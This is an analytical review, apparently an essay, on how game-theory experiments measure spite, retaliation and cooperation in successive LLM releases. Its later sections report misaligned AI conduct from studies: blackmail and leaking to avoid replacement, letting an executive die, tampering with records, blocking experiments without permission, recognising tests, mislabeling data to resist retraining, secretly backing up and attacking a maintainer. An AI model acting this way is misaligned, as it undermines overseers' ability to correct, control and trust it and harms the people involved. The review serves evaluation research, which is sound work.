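| | Deterrence | Vengefulness | Spite toward anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other player cheated, more rounds to come | Pays to harm | Pays to harm | Pays to harm |
| Other player cheated, final round | Doesn't pay | Pays to harm | Pays to harm |
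| Other player was fair, final round | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays to harm |

A purely selfish model punishes only when it expects to get back at least what it gives up, so it also stops in the final round. A model that enforces fairness on principle would behave like the vengeful one, so the table can't be used to distinguish them.

The final-round test also assumes that the model takes into account that the game is ending, and some models don't. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, told models from the Qwen 2.5 family that they were playing the last round of a group game. The largest model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings tested, although it could no longer gain from other players' goodwill. If such a model punished in the last round, it might only be following a habit suited to longer games. *Communication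 Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes a Qwen agent that did take the ending into account, keeping its tokens in round 10 because there would be no more chances for cooperation or punishment. Testers can check whether a model does this by seeing whether its other choices change in the last round.

It's safer to use a one-shot game or to state the number of rounds clearly. Singh and colleagues ran some of their games with a 5% chance of stopping after each round. That is a sensible way to study long-term cooperation, but players never know which round is the last, so deterrence remains a possible motive throughout.

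### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split 100 points and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. On average, proposers offer about 40% of the points and responders reject about 16% of offers.

Rejecting an offer means giving up points to harm the proposer. A responder who rejects an offer of 20 loses 20 points and the proposer loses 80, so in the simple model rejection requires s > 20/80 = 0.25. Rejecting an even split requires s > 1. When the players meet only once, neither deterrence nor self-interest is a reason to reject.

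The ultimatum game doesn't isolate spite, however, because a low offer is both unequal and insulting. In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Levine (1998) estimated how much spite there is in the population partly from ultimatum games, using a model in which a player's spite also depends on how spiteful they believe the other player is. The baseline estimates imply that 72% of people would give up more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar. That is hard to believe, and suggests that much of the apparent spite is resentment of unfair offers. One remedy is to have a random device choose the offer, so that the responder can't blame the other player for it.

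### Punishing on behalf of someone else

In third-party punishment, an observer sees one player treat another unfairly and can pay to punish the offender. The observer hasn't been harmed, so personal revenge can't be the motive. An observer who will never meet either player again also has no selfish reason to deter the offender. The observer might still punish out of a principle of fairness, indignation on the victim's behalf, general spite or concern for reputation.

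Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, measured how much reputation affects punishment. Their agents ran on GPT-4o and could pay $2 to take $6 from someone who had refused to share. When agents knew that a future partner would hear about their decision, 64.8% punished, compared with 48.9% when the decision was private. So reputation explains about 16 points, and most of the punishment has some other cause. But the researchers had given the agents a variety of human personas, and without these every agent punished, so the percentages depend heavily on the personas used.

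A vengeful model should punish more often when it is the victim than when someone else is, so comparing third-party punishment with punishment for harm to oneself gives a rough test of vengefulness. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports one-shot games of both kinds, with 100 trials per model. GPT-4o punished 98 times when someone else was the victim and only 13 times when it was the victim itself. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, punished 59 and 4 times. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek models punished more often in both games, but none of them punished more for harm to itself than for harm to someone else, so the behavior of all six models looks more like rule enforcement than revenge.

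*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of third-party punishment by language models, suggests that the rule can be crude. The study used 1,017 agents from each of four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) and gave each agent the profile of a real human participant. Every agent and every human observed 60 cases in which one player divided 30 points with a partner, in splits ranging from 15–15 to 20–10. The observer had 10 points and could spend between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

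GPT-3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 punished far more often than people did, with odds 12 to 45 times as high. People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment rate jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed about the same up to 20–10. The price affected the models less, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more, which no theory of spite explains.

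The jump is good evidence against general spite. If an observer must give up 3 points to punish, wiping out a fair divider's 15 points requires s > 3/15 = 0.20, and wiping out an unfair divider's 16 requires s > 3/16 ≈ 0.19. An observer who simply liked harming people would therefore treat the two almost identically. The models instead took everything from a divider over one point of unfairness, which can reasonably be called punitive. The game offered no milder penalty, so it can't show whether they would have preferred one.

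Liu and colleagues also asked the participants to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, before and after deciding. In people, the pleasantness rating was weakly related to punishing an unfair split (a correlation of −0.19, after allowing for cost). The correlation was −0.73 in o3-mini and −0.62 in DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict each decision and calculated how much each factor contributed. Cost accounted for 31% in people and between 11% and 28% in the four language models. The pleasantness rating contributed most in the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, at over 40%. These two models were less like people in how strongly their ratings were related to punishment, but they were more sensitive to cost than DeepSeek-V3 and so closer to people in that respect.

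Just being asked to rate their feelings made the models more likely to punish. The effect was stronger than in people for three of the four models, and about the same for o3-mini. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that something like an emotional state guides the models' decisions. They may be right, but the question could also simply be a cue that people get angry in this kind of situation. Either way, a tester who added a question about feelings when testing a new version could see punitiveness appear to rise even if the new version were no more punitive than the old one.

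### Public goods and costly punishment

A public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. In Teo's version, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and choose how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player loses 0.6 for each token contributed, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. The selfish choice is to contribute nothing and still collect a share of what the others put in, which economists call free-riding. In a second stage, players see what the others gave and can pay 1 token to remove 3 from anyone they choose.

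The contribution stage mostly measures self-interest and generosity. The punishment stage is harder to interpret, because punishing a free-rider halfway through the game could come from any of the motives in the table above. Punishing a generous player, however, can't be meant to discourage free-riding. It could be spite, and in people it is sometimes revenge by free-riders on the cooperators who punished them.

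Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, in ten-round games. In the human experiments Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. In the models, it lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. One reason may be that several models punished high contributors more. Each extra token a player contributed brought them 0.62 more units of punishment in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 at 7 billion and 0.41 at 14 billion. At 3 billion there was almost no relationship, and the largest model punished low contributors instead.

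The misdirected punishment doesn't seem to be revenge. The correlation between how much punishment a model received in one round and how much it gave out in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every size. At 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, the models were already punishing generous players in the first round, before anyone could have wronged them. (At 7 billion the first-round pattern ran the other way, which Teo's explanation doesn't cover.)

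The models' payments to hurt generous strangers look more like confusion than a stable preference, so it would be a mistake to call them spite, even though they fit the literal definition. The effect changed direction with model size and shifted substantially with the wording of the sanction. The models may just have attached larger penalties to larger numbers. Trials in which punishment removes nothing would help to settle this.

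When Teo's software couldn't read a model's answer, it recorded a punishment of zero. Teo argues that this matters little for the correlations, but scattered false zeros tend to pull a correlation toward zero, so the models may have retaliated somewhat more than the figures show. The models are also small by current standards.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the sanctioning group could spend a token to give another member 1 token or remove 3 from them. Each player earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed anything.

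| | Average contribution | Share of free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (earlier experiment) | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

Free-riders here are players who contributed 5 tokens or fewer. Most were reasoning models, and the reason given in their outputs was often that contributing nothing would maximize their own payoff. Self-interest is enough to explain this behavior, without spite. However, o3-mini free-rode in only 7% of cases at its low reasoning setting and never at its medium one. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting each come from a single run.

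Every model rewarded more than it punished, while people did the reverse, but the ratio depends on how much there was to punish. GPT-4o never met a free-rider, so its score of zero is little evidence of how it would treat one. The o1-mini result is more informative because free-riders were very common and the model still rewarded more than it punished. However, it joined the sanctioning group only 28% of the time, and the free-riders may have mostly stayed out of that group, leaving few to punish. A better measure would be punishment per free-rider encountered, alongside punishment per generous player.

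Models also seem unlikely to propose this kind of punishment on their own. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had agents discuss and write rules for their own group in 30 separate runs. The agents often proposed penalties, but only ones that an overseer or the simulation would administer. None proposed that members pay to punish each other.

### Wording, labels and opponents

A player who cares only about payoffs, spiteful or not, should behave the same when the relative payoffs stay the same. Multiplying every payoff by ten, for example, doesn't change c/k. Yet *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that Mistral Large defected more in the prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs were larger. With very small payoffs and a prompt in Vietnamese, Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently misread the units and maximized penalties it should have minimized, which would be easy to mistake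 for malice on a graph.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested such effects systematically in 12 open models. Presenting the same information differently changed behavior in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as by adding moral language or a selfish persona, did so in 56 of 111. Yet just listing the same two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Affonso guarded against this by randomizing the order and the labels.

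The effects of wording are harder to remove by randomizing, because two versions may react to the same wording differently. In Teo's experiments, smaller models contributed more when the prompt described the game as a competition, and larger ones contributed less. A competitive prompt could therefore make a larger successor look more selfish than its predecessor when a neutral prompt might not. Teo also called the same costly sanction a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points". No word consistently raised or lowered contributions, but in the 14-billion-parameter model contributions ranged from 5.9 to 10.7 tokens depending on the word, a larger difference than adding the punishment stage had made.

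Instructions about how to think also affect a model's choices. Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of one-shot public goods games when it answered directly, and in 33% when they led it through 15 steps of reasoning.

Finally, a model's behavior depends on the other players. When Li and Shirado put two copies of GPT-4o and two of o1 in a group for ten rounds, GPT-4o became less cooperative, o1 became more cooperative, and overall cooperation fell from about 58% to below 50%. If testers let each version play against copies of itself, a small difference between versions in the first round can become large by the last. Giving both versions the same scripted opponents prevents this.

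### Are the models just reciting textbooks?

The prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model may have learned what people usually do in them. It could reject a low offer by reproducing that pattern, without weighing the payoffs. A difference between two versions might then reflect only a difference in their training data.

Bin Tareaf tested this by changing the payoffs so that the textbook answer was no longer the most profitable. In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points instead of nothing, so the sensible policy was to reject offers below 40 and accept offers above it. Each model saw a fixed schedule of offers from 10 to 50 points, so the results didn't depend on its partner's proposals. Of the 12 models, only the one trained for reasoning switched from rejecting to accepting in the right place. Two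 others moved their threshold part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold.

So for most of these models, the rejection rate in the standard game is weak evidence of motives. Teo concluded something similar about Qwen 2.5. Its largest model cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but did not account for the final round when there was one. It seemed to recall an answer for each type of game rather than work one out.

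A recited answer is weak evidence of a disposition, because it may disappear as soon as the situation stops resembling the textbook. It could still do harm. An AI agent that has memorized "punish any unfairness" could do real damage in a marketplace, whether or not it understands why people punish. The objection that models are only reciting is probably weaker for current models than for the ones Bin Tareaf tested, which were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Most leading models now reason before they answer, and the one reasoning model in that study followed the payoffs.

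Altered games can be better tests of spite than the originals. Suppose the responder gets 40 points for rejecting and the proposer still gets nothing. A responder who rejects an offer of 45 then gives up only 5 points and destroys 55 of the proposer's. This requires an s of 5/55, or about 0.09, compared with 45/55, or about 0.82, in the standard game. A model that rejects 37 and accepts 45 is choosing the larger payoff each time, and has passed up a chance to hurt the proposer at little loss to itself.

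## What has changed from one release to the next?

Affonso compared releases by giving 38 games to 25 models from seven developers, for a total of 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. The models' willingness to cooperate has changed greatly between releases, and in opposite directions at different companies.

Ten of the games measure cooperation. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three are public goods games, and the others involve a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill and a bar that gets too crowded. A model's cooperation rate is the average share of rounds in which it chose the cooperative option. In one series of OpenAI models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. In Google's Flash series, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Anthropic's four larger models all scored between 69.0% and 71.5%. For comparison, people cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's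 dilemmas.

The models differed much less in games of coordination and competition, such as auctions. Affonso suggests that models learn similar strategic skills from similar text, while each company's later training determines how cooperative its models become. If so, a company could change how its model treats partners without changing the model's general ability, and capability tests wouldn't reveal the change.

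### Comparing models of the same size

The OpenAI series runs from GPT-4o Mini through GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5 Nano. Nano models are smaller than Mini models, so the series mixes changes between generations with changes in size. Within the GPT-4.1 generation alone, the Mini model cooperated in 38.5% of rounds and the Nano model in 15.1%. GPT-5.4, which is newer and larger than GPT-5 Nano, cooperated in 48.4%, nearly as often as GPT-4o Mini. Following each size separately gives a more mixed picture:

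| Series | Cooperation rate (%) | Retaliation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini: GPT-4o, 4.1, 5 | 50.3 → 38.5 → 6.3 | 48.9 → 57.3 → 7.7 |
| OpenAI Nano: GPT-4.1, 5 | 15.1 → 1.5 | 29.1 → 1.1 |
| OpenAI full size: GPT-4.1, 5.3, 5.4 | 53.7 → 23.0 → 48.4 | 70.7 → 32.2 → 60.0 |
| Google Flash: Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3 | 8.3 → 28.5 → 56.8 | 6.4 → 42.9 → 83.3 |
| Google Pro: Gemini 3, 3.1 | 56.2 → 35.7 | 74.7 → 62.4 |
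| Claude Sonnet: 4.5, 4.6 | 69.0 → 70.9 | 79.9 → 87.6 |
| Claude Opus: 4.5, 4.6 | 70.4 → 71.5 | 86.3 → 88.3 |

Retaliation here means how much more often a model defects after its opponent has defected than after its opponent has cooperated.

The Mini and Flash results are the most reliable because all six models took part in the same tournament and completed over 400 cooperation trials each, so their confidence intervals are at most about seven points wide. Neither the average level of cooperation nor the ordering of models persisted. GPT-4o Mini cooperated six times as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but two generations later Gemini 3 Flash cooperated nine times as often as GPT-5 Mini.

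The larger models show no steady trend. OpenAI's fell by 31 points and then regained 25. Google's Pro model lost about 20 points between versions 3 and 3.1, so the rise at Google did not occur in all of its models.

The defection rate rose from 49.7% in GPT-4o Mini to 93.7% in GPT-5 Mini, which is slightly less than double. Affonso wrongly warns that a company upgrading from the first to the second would get a model that defects 33 times as often. That number is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

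Comparisons between sizes are also complicated by the fact that large and small models faced different opponents. The 16 smaller models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. The nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. A model that answers cooperation with cooperation will score higher against friendlier opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 50% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.6's. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did and reacted in its usual way, the 32-point gap between them would have shrunk to about 17 points. This estimate is rough because Opus prompted some of its opponents' cooperation by cooperating first, but it still weakens Affonso's suggestion that Anthropic's training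 makes more capable models more cooperative.

Each row of the table stays within one of the two designs, which mostly avoids this problem. But a single trial per combination leaves wide margins of error for the larger models. The data for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are consistent with anything from a 10-point fall to a 12-point rise. The changes in OpenAI's full-size models and Google's Pro models are too large to attribute to these margins. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in 62.5% of first rounds, compared with 86.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, when the opponent hadn't yet done anything to react to.

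The central finding still holds, since two series of small models changed by more than 40 points over two generations and two series of larger models changed by 20 to 25 points in a single release. Affonso's claim that the developer is the best predictor of cooperation is less well supported. It fits Anthropic's larger models, but those cover only versions 4.5 and 4.6, and the ranges for OpenAI and Google overlap almost completely.

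The cause of the changes is unknown. Reasoning is one possible cause, since Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o cooperated far less when they had it reason through many steps. However, turning reasoning on hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8% without it, 39.3% with it) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.5% and 26.5%), so reasoning alone probably doesn't explain a change of 40 points.

### Did the models become more retaliatory?

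Gemini Flash's retaliation score rose from 6.4 to 83.3 points over three generations, almost entirely because the model defected less often after the other player cooperated. Gemini 2.0 Flash defected after 87.5% of cooperative moves, and Gemini 3 Flash after only 16.4%. After a defection, the two defected at similar rates, 93.9% and 99.7%. A model can only withdraw cooperation that it was offering, so a friendlier successor will often look more retaliatory.

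The change from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-4.1 Mini looks more like a real increase in retaliation. The newer model cooperated with cooperators about as often as before (62.9% of the time, compared with 67.2%), but it cooperated after only 5.6% of defections, down from 18.3%. GPT-5 Mini, in contrast, defected against nearly everyone.

Affonso sorts the models into groups by two rates, how often they cooperate after cooperation and how often they do so after a defection, which the study calls forgiveness:

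| Group | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocators | Over 60% | Under 10% | All six Claude models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 Flash |
| Grudge-holders | Over 60% | Under 3% | Gemini 3 Flash, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro |
| Moderate reciprocators | At least 40%, but outside the strict group | Less than after cooperation | GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Ministral 14B |
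| Weak reciprocators | 20–40% | Less than after cooperation | GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5.3 |
| Unconditional defectors | Under 20% | Under 10% | GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anti-reciprocators | Less than after defection | More than after cooperation | Llama 3.3 70B |

Taken at face value, these groups imply that Google turned an unconditional defector into a grudge-holder in two steps. Most of the boundaries are reasonable, but the one between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders rests on a few percentage points in the forgiveness rate. GPT-4.1 forgave only 1.5% of defections, which should make it a grudge-holder by Affonso's thresholds, yet the study lists it as a strict reciprocator. Some of the rates also rest on very small counts. Gemini 3 Pro forgave about 5 of 181 defections and Claude Opus 4.5 about 7 of 172, so a couple of moves separate a grudge-holder from a strict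 reciprocator. The contrast is solid only for models with thousands of observations, such as Gemini 3 Flash, which forgave 0.3% of defections, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which forgave 5.1%.

Even there, "grudge" may be the wrong word. A tit-for-tat player never cooperates immediately after a defection, so its forgiveness rate is zero, the same as a grim-trigger player's. The two differ only after the opponent resumes cooperating, when the tit-for-tat player also cooperates but the grim-trigger player keeps defecting. Affonso's measure uses only the previous round, so it can't distinguish them. Testing Gemini 3 against an opponent that defects only in round 3 would show whether it holds a grudge. If a new version took longer than its predecessor to resume cooperating with that opponent, this would be much better evidence of growing vengefulness than any figure in the table.

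### What happens in the last round

The prompts state how many rounds a game has, so a selfish player should defect in the tenth, when the opponent can no longer respond. People typically still cooperate 10–20% of the time at that point. The models vary far more:

| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
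| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso describes three types of player. Some Claude models cooperate to the end, Gemini 3 Pro builds trust and then exploits it, and GPT-5 Nano defects throughout.

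Sonnet 4.5 fits none of these types, and it provides the most useful comparison between releases. Its average cooperation rate was 69.0% and that of its successor, Sonnet 4.6, was 70.9%, so a developer comparing only the averages would have missed a large difference in the last round. Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell by almost half in that round, round 10, while Sonnet 4.6's didn't fall at all. The resulting 27-point difference is unlikely to be chance with roughly 90 trials each.

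Defecting in the last round is no more a sign of spite than defecting in a one-shot game, so Gemini's sudden switch is no reason to suspect it. Continued cooperation by the two Opus models and Sonnet 4.6 is evidence against spite, provided that they took the end of the game into account. Affonso can't rule out that they didn't. The same doubt applies to the change between the two Sonnets, since the newer one may be kinder or may give less weight to the round number.

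Models that clearly react to the last round, such as Gemini 3 Pro, would be good subjects for a final-round punishment test.

Affonso's newest models date from early 2026, and developers have since replaced several of them. Newer game studies don't always use newer models. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) ran 100-round games with five small open models, each from a different developer. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round, whether it kept the same partner or met changing ones, while people's cooperation fell from 56.1% to 28.5% when partners changed. These results help show how little some models respond to their circumstances, but the study tested only one version per developer, so it doesn't add to any comparison across releases.

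### Blackmail in successive Claude models

Anthropic has tested many Claude releases for a different kind of hostile behavior, coercion. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon, and also that he is having an affair. In one version of the scenario, the model has instructions to serve American interests and its replacement has opposing goals. In another, it has no such instructions and the replacement shares its goals. A separate scenario involves no threat to the model, but lets it leak confidential blueprints to a rival company that shares its goal. The researchers ran each model 100 times in each:

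| Model | Blackmail, threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, threat only | Leak, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |

How much changed between two releases depends heavily on which behavior was measured and under what conditions. Between Sonnet 3.6 and Sonnet 3.7, blackmail fell by 22 points when the model faced both pressures, but by 62 points when it faced only the threat. Leaking fell by 96 points. Under strong pressure, most models score near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for differences between them. Two behaviors can also change in opposite directions, which a single score for "ruthlessness" would hide.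 From Opus 3 to Opus 4, blackmail rose sharply while leaking fell by about a third.

The improvement in Sonnet 3.7 also didn't last. Blackmail under threat alone rose from 1% back to 25% in Sonnet 4. In a more extreme scenario, the executive is trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model can cancel the emergency alert. Sonnet 3.6 let him die in 93% of runs, Sonnet 3.7 in none and Sonnet 4 in 22%.

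Part of the difference between releases may come from the prompts, which Anthropic's researchers repeatedly adjusted to make Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. These two have the highest blackmail rates of any Claude model in both conditions. The adjustments can't be the full explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96% with the same prompt, but other Claude versions might have scored higher on prompts fitted to them.

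None of this amounts to spite, because blackmail in this scenario is a way to stay in operation or protect a goal. The models usually presented it that way in their written reasoning, and none of them blackmailed anyone when the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals. Even when Sonnet 3.6 told the executive's wife about the affair, its stated plan was to create a crisis that would distract him from the shutdown. Researchers could test for vengefulness by changing the scenario slightly, so that the shutdown is irreversible but the model still has a few minutes to act. Exposing the affair could no longer save the model, so a model that did it anyway would look vengeful.

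### What a score of zero means

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. Anthropic made major changes to its safety training after Claude 4. It now believes that the earlier blackmail came mainly from pretraining, and that the training that followed, mostly on ordinary conversations, had failed to suppress it in models acting as agents.

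Two models can both score near zero on a test and still have very different dispositions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero because Anthropic had trained it on invented scenarios that resembled the test. In situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. Comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 on blackmail alone would therefore suggest that nothing had changed between them.

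Anthropic trained one model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice, and another on scenarios resembling the test. The first model's test scores improved as much as the second's, although the second's dataset was 28 times as large. The first also did better on a broader assessment of misbehavior. A tester who sees a score fall therefore needs to know what the developer trained on, because the score is a much weaker measure of the disposition if the training data resembled the test.

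Some of the newer models also recognized the test. Developers usually describe a new model's safety tests in a system card. The card for Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, left out full results for three scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5's responses had often included remarks that these looked like tests, as Sonnet 4.5's had earlier, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent behavior in a real situation. Withholding them was reasonable, but it left a gap in the published series where the rates fell most.

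In later work, Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal signs that Sonnet 4.5 suspected a test. Its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, still well below both of Sonnet 4's rates. Recognizing the test may therefore explain part of the fall, although suppressing a few internal signs may not remove a model's suspicion completely.

A suite is no longer useful for comparing new models once they all score zero on it. Anthropic reports continued improvement on its broader automated assessment, whose overall category is "misaligned behavior". Scores in that category can improve while a narrower tendency, such as threatening people who get in the model's way, stays the same. To track hostility across system cards, readers would need each card to report the same narrow measure from the same scenarios.

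### Newer scenarios and a warning about rates

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, followed up the blackmail study with new scenarios, although they did not run a new blackmail series. Three of the scenarios include four successive Opus models. In the first, an agent in an AI lab objects to an experiment that is about to start. In the second, a company founder asks for help that would conceal a payment to himself. In the third, an agent believes that its company is misreporting a safety result. The researchers ran each model 20 times per scenario and counted how often it did the following:

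| Runs out of 20 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked or changed the experiment without permission, but told the team | 8 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| Tampered with records to protect the founder | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sent confidential information outside the company | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. Twenty runs are enough to show that a behavior recurs, but they leave wide margins of error. Opus 4.5 intervened in 8 of 20 runs, so its true rate could easily be anywhere from 22% to 61%, and its difference from Opus 4.6 could well be chance. The fall from 13 to 2 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is too large to attribute to chance, but it comes from one scenario. In the leaking scenario, Opus 4.7 had the highest count of the four models.

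The other reason for the warning is that the researchers searched for failures. They developed the first scenario mainly with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, keeping details that made those models misbehave. A model that scores low might misbehave if the details were different. In the leaking scenario, earlier drafts with a more active human colleague led Opus 4.5 to leak more often than the final version did, so its score of zero depends partly on which draft the team used.

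This kind of search can make a new release look safer than it is. Suppose testers try 50 wordings on an old model, keep the one that produces the most threats, and then give it to the successor. The old model's high score will be due partly to luck and partly to quirks the successor doesn't share. The successor will probably score lower even if it is just as inclined to make threats overall. Testers can avoid this by choosing the scenarios before they see results from either version, or by searching equally hard for failures in both. Lynch and colleagues call for fixed, shared scenarios that favor no model family.

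One of their experiments is less vulnerable to the problem because it compares each model with itself. Models had to label transcripts in which another AI refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that transcripts with this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in 62.2% of cases, Opus 4.7 in 83.3% and Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the prompt said instead that the other label would have this effect, Opus 4.8's error rate fell to 3.3%. The models seem to have mislabeled transcripts to protect behavior they approved of. This isn't spite, but the same method would work well for measuring spite. Testers could change only whether the other party in a scenario had cheated, then check whether the effect of that change was the same in each release.

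An incident outside the laboratory came closer to retaliation. A human maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind. They built a scenario inspired by the episode, but in theirs the agent faced being shut down. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly backed itself up and did not attack anyone. How often each release would retaliate against a person who rejected its work is still unknown, but it would be easy to test.

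### Trustworthiness and moral values

Results on broader benchmarks also suggest that a disposition measured in one release is a poor guide to the next. *The Moving Target* (2026) tests three successive generations from each of four open model families: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. It uses five benchmarks related to trustworthiness, each with three versions of the prompt, for a total of 180 evaluations and 36,000 decisions. The average change between neighboring generations was well above what one would expect if nothing had changed. The result held when the researchers left out any one benchmark or family.

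The measure ignores the direction of change, so a model family that became more trustworthy counts the same as one that became less so. The finding therefore shows that old scores become outdated, but it doesn't show that later models are worse.

Evidence on moral values may point the other way. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) used short moral stories to compare six AI platforms and found mostly stable profiles, with a few exceptions. However, two versions that care equally about fairness might still differ in whether they forgive a cheat or punish him severely. Stable moral values would be reassuring about spite only if researchers also showed that those values predict how a model treats someone who has wronged it.

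### Simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had leading models play opposing states in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model chose an action from a numbered ladder, with higher numbers for more escalation and negative numbers for concessions. No model ever chose a negative number. Claude typically peaked at around 850, while GPT-5.2 twice reached 1,000, a full strategic nuclear war. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step and a random "accident" built into the game pushed it higher. A comparison based only on final outcomes would have wrongly attributed that escalation to the model's choices.

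*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead asked models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by specialists. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

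Both studies compare models from different companies. Jensen and colleagues tested only one version from each developer, so their results can't show whether a newer release escalates more than its predecessor. But they have published the scenarios and answers, which would make a good baseline for testing later versions.

Their results also show that testers making such a comparison would need to give both versions the same countries and the same wording, and repeat each prompt many times. In the escalation scenarios, the models answered each prompt five times, with only the order of the options changed, and all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three did so more often when the prompt added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

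Averages can also hide how often a model recommends the most dangerous actions. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of cases, more than any other model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of cases. If its successor recommended conventional threats slightly more often but never recommended a nuclear strike, its average level of escalation might rise even though it was less dangerous.

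### The missing series for spite

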